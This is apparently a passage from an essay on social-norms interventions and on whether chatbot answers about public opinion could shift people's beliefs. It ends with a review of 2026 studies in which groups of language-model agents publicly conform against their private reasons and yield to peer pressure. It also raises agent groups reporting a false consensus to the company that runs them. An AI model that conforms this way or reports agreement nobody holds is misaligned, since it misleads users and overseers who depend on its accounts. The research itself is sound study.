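American universities have long tried to reduce drinking by telling students that their peers drink less than students assume. By 2002, nearly half of 746 colleges in one survey had run such campaigns. Some worked, others made no substantial difference, and a few were followed by more drinking. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) suspected that people who hear the average move toward it, whether they start above or below it. A student who hears that most of his peers have "four or fewer" drinks at a party may cut down if he usually has eight, but may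 drink more if he usually has none.

They tested the idea on electricity use in 290 Californian households. Researchers read the meters and left notes on the doors saying how much the household had used and how much the average neighbour had used. On half the notes they also drew a face, smiling if the household had used less than average and frowning if it had used more. The table shows average daily use in kilowatt-hours before the first note and in the week after it:

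| Household and note | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High users, average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| High users, average and frown | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Low users, average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Low users, average and smile | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Low users used more after learning the average, unless the note also had a smile on it. But every household got a note, and households that happen to use little in one fortnight tend to use more in the next anyway, so the fairest comparison is between low users with and without the smile. A rough calculation from the published figures puts that difference at 1.4 standard errors in the first week, which is weak evidence, and about 2 over the following three weeks, which is somewhat stronger.

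The face also showed the researchers' approval, not the neighbours'. Similarly, an assistant that congratulates a user would not be telling her what people around her think.

Opower, a company founded on these findings, has since sent reports that combine the neighbours' average energy use with a sign of approval to more than 60 million households. In 2018, Schultz and colleagues put the average saving at 2% to 5% in trials that mostly had proper control groups. But politically conservative households that used more energy than the norm, gave nothing to environmental groups and didn't pay for renewable energy increased their use after getting the reports. Perhaps they didn't want to resemble the people who were saving energy.

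The best-known evidence that reporting misconduct spreads it comes from Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were taking more than a ton of fossilised wood a month. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, left marked pieces along three paths and rotated four signs at the entrances:

| Message on the sign | Pieces stolen |
|---|---|
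| Many past visitors have removed wood | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 1.67% |

These percentages are based on small numbers. Visitors took 19 of 240 pieces under the first sign and 5 of 300 under the last, and one person could have taken several. The difference between the two signs about past visitors was not statistically reliable.

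All four conditions had a sign, so the table can't show whether the first message increased theft or merely failed to prevent it. A passage quoted in a blog post, Isegoria's *Everybody Else is Stealing Petrified Wood*, gives a theft rate of 2.92% with no sign, which would mean that the message nearly tripled theft. But according to a summary by the Land and Water Partnership, a similar message reduced straying from paths in a California test. About 31% of hikers left the paths when there was no sign, 19% when a sign said that many past visitors had done so, and 5% when a sign asked them not to. Perhaps hikers already assumed that straying was common and learned from the sign mainly that it did damage.

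Reporting misconduct therefore seems unlikely to spread it in every case. The risk is probably greatest when the reported rate is higher than the user expected and the answer doesn't suggest that people disapprove. If a user asks whether drivers in his city bribe the police, a model can give the best estimate and, if most people there condemn bribery, say so. Leaving out the estimate would mislead him and make the answer useless to a journalist who asked the same question.

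### From one answer to the next survey

In all these experiments, the message came from researchers, an employer or a park. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people's beliefs about others change when a chatbot tells them what others approve of. People may trust a chatbot less than a survey company, or they may believe it more readily because it answers their own question. A chatbot also answers each user privately, whereas people who pass a sign can see that others have read it.

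If chatbots do change such beliefs, their answers could affect the data that developers later use. In the invented country, it might happen like this with a model that follows perceived approval:

1. A woman asks what people think of working wives, and the model tells her that opinion leans slightly against them.
2. She had guessed as much, and is now surer of it.
3. She turns down a job and warns her cousin that people would talk.
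4. The neighbours see one fewer wife at work, and the cousin takes the warning as a sign of what the family thinks.
5. The next survey of perceptions again finds an average guess of 45%. Posts that users have written in the meantime enter the text on which developers train the next base model.

A model that reported the 80% would start a different sequence. Suppose that in each round, a share u of the population asks the model, and those who ask move a fraction r of the way towards its figure. If they are otherwise typical,

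new average guess = old average guess + u × r × (model's figure − old average guess)

With u = 0.3 and r = 0.5, a model that reports 80% shrinks the perception gap by 15% each round, from 35 points to about 30 after one round and 16 after five. A model retrained each round on the latest guesses reports 45% every time, so the gap stays at 35 points.

Some people adjust their own views to the norm they think exists, as the men in Prentice and Miller's study of Princeton students did, and this may be a worse outcome than the gap staying open. If personal approval moved 5% of the way towards the average guess each round, it would fall from 80% to about 66% in ten rounds. The perception gap would shrink to 21 points without any change in the average guess.

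These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. People also hear from relatives, television and each other, and the effect of a single answer may fade within weeks. Conversation seems to matter a lot. In another survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, Saudi men who often discussed with friends and relatives whether women should work outside the home had very small misperceptions, while those who rarely did had very large ones. If people ask a chatbot instead of each other, even a model that gives the right figure could remove one way neighbours learn each other's views.

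An experiment could test the first links. Researchers would randomly assign people to an assistant that reports personal approval, one that reports perceived approval, or one that answers the same question without describing public opinion. They would then measure participants' beliefs about their neighbours and participants' own behaviour, that day and several months later. A fourth group could read the approval figure in a survey company's leaflet, to test whether it matters that a chatbot delivers it.

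### Groups of model agents

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (Yashwanth YS, 2026) looked for the same dynamics in groups of AI agents. In each group, 20 copies of a model discussed a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. The prompts gave 16 of them private reasons to oppose the policy, told them that others seemed to support it, and asked them to fit in. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, 64% to 94% of these opponents avoided opposing the policy in public. In the three models tested on this point, opponents then guessed on average that 42% to 66% of the group privately opposed it, when the true figure was 80%.

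This looks like pluralistic ignorance, but the prompts supplied much of it, including the private beliefs. Conformity was still 52% to 92% without both the hint about others' support and the request to fit in, so those instructions don't explain everything. But the automatic scoring counted neutral remarks as conforming, even though an agent that hedges is not clearly pretending to agree.

YS then had one participant voice doubts and ask whether anyone agreed. This led to a large rise in open opposition in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the models, but in 48% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's figure was 64% with a vaguer message that several people had privately shared the same concerns, and 25% with the announcement of an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the policy. In Riyadh, by contrast, a plain statistic changed what men did, though the two results aren't directly comparable because the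 men made a private choice and the agents had to speak up in front of the group.

YS infers that simulations with such agents make norms look more stable than they are among people, citing sudden changes such as the fall of the Berlin Wall. That may be so, but dissenters who won followers are more likely to be remembered than those who didn't. YS included no matched groups of people, so nobody knows how often a lone objector would have succeeded with them.

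Agents seem to respond to social pressure as well as to information. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, told each model that it preferred either an apple or a banana as a room decoration and that its peers preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models gave in to their peers more often when the ballot showed their name than when it was secret. A fifth, GPT-5.1, did so when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review or that the group would keep working together. The sixth, a small Llama model, didn't conform under any condition.

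A model may vote for a banana because its prompt mentions a performance review, but no one will actually review its performance. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that this conformity is not yet a norm, because no agent in the experiment can reward or punish another. It proposes giving agents that power and seeing whether different groups settle on different rules. If every group settled on the same rule, the cause would more likely be a bias built into the model.

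Other findings are also hard to apply to people. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all the models tested conformed, but ten other participants often had no more influence than five. The effect also levelled off in Solomon Asch's original experiments on people, after three or four opponents, but a similar pattern doesn't establish a similar cause. The simulated version of the Princeton drinking studies in *HumanStudy-Bench* leaves out the follow-up in which men's own views changed.

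These experiments are more informative about how agents might affect people. If a company has ten agents discuss a proposal and report back, they could report agreement on a view that none of them would have reached alone. Agents that post online could add a similar false consensus to the text that people read and developers train models on.

### Acting before the neighbours have heard

The user in the invented country may be worse off for being the first to learn that 80% approve. In the earlier example, she gained 10 points from the job but lost 15 because 60% of the people she knew criticised her. Learning the figure doesn't reduce that criticism, because her neighbours haven't learned it. If they all learned it too, and only one in ten of those who approve still criticised her, her critics would fall to 28% of the population. She would then lose 7 points and come out 3 ahead.

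A true statement can be a good basis for action if the whole village hears it but a poor one if only one woman does. An assistant that answers each user privately can't tell her how many of her neighbours have heard it.

Average approval also doesn't show how the few people who could seriously harm a woman would react if she took a job. If her husband would throw her out, the approval of four in five of her compatriots would hardly help her. In 2011, Saudi law stopped requiring women to have a guardian's permission to work, but Bursztyn and colleagues note that many employers went on asking for it. They don't report whether anyone criticised or punished the wives who applied for jobs, so their results can't show that acting on the correction was safe.

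That is a reason to add a warning to the figure rather than withhold it. Without the figure, she might turn down a job her family would have been glad for her to take, and have no reason to ask them. The assistant can remind her that she knows better than any survey who could make her life difficult, and suggest a step she could easily reverse. The Saudi women who chose the mall were committing to a single day's work, with their transport paid.
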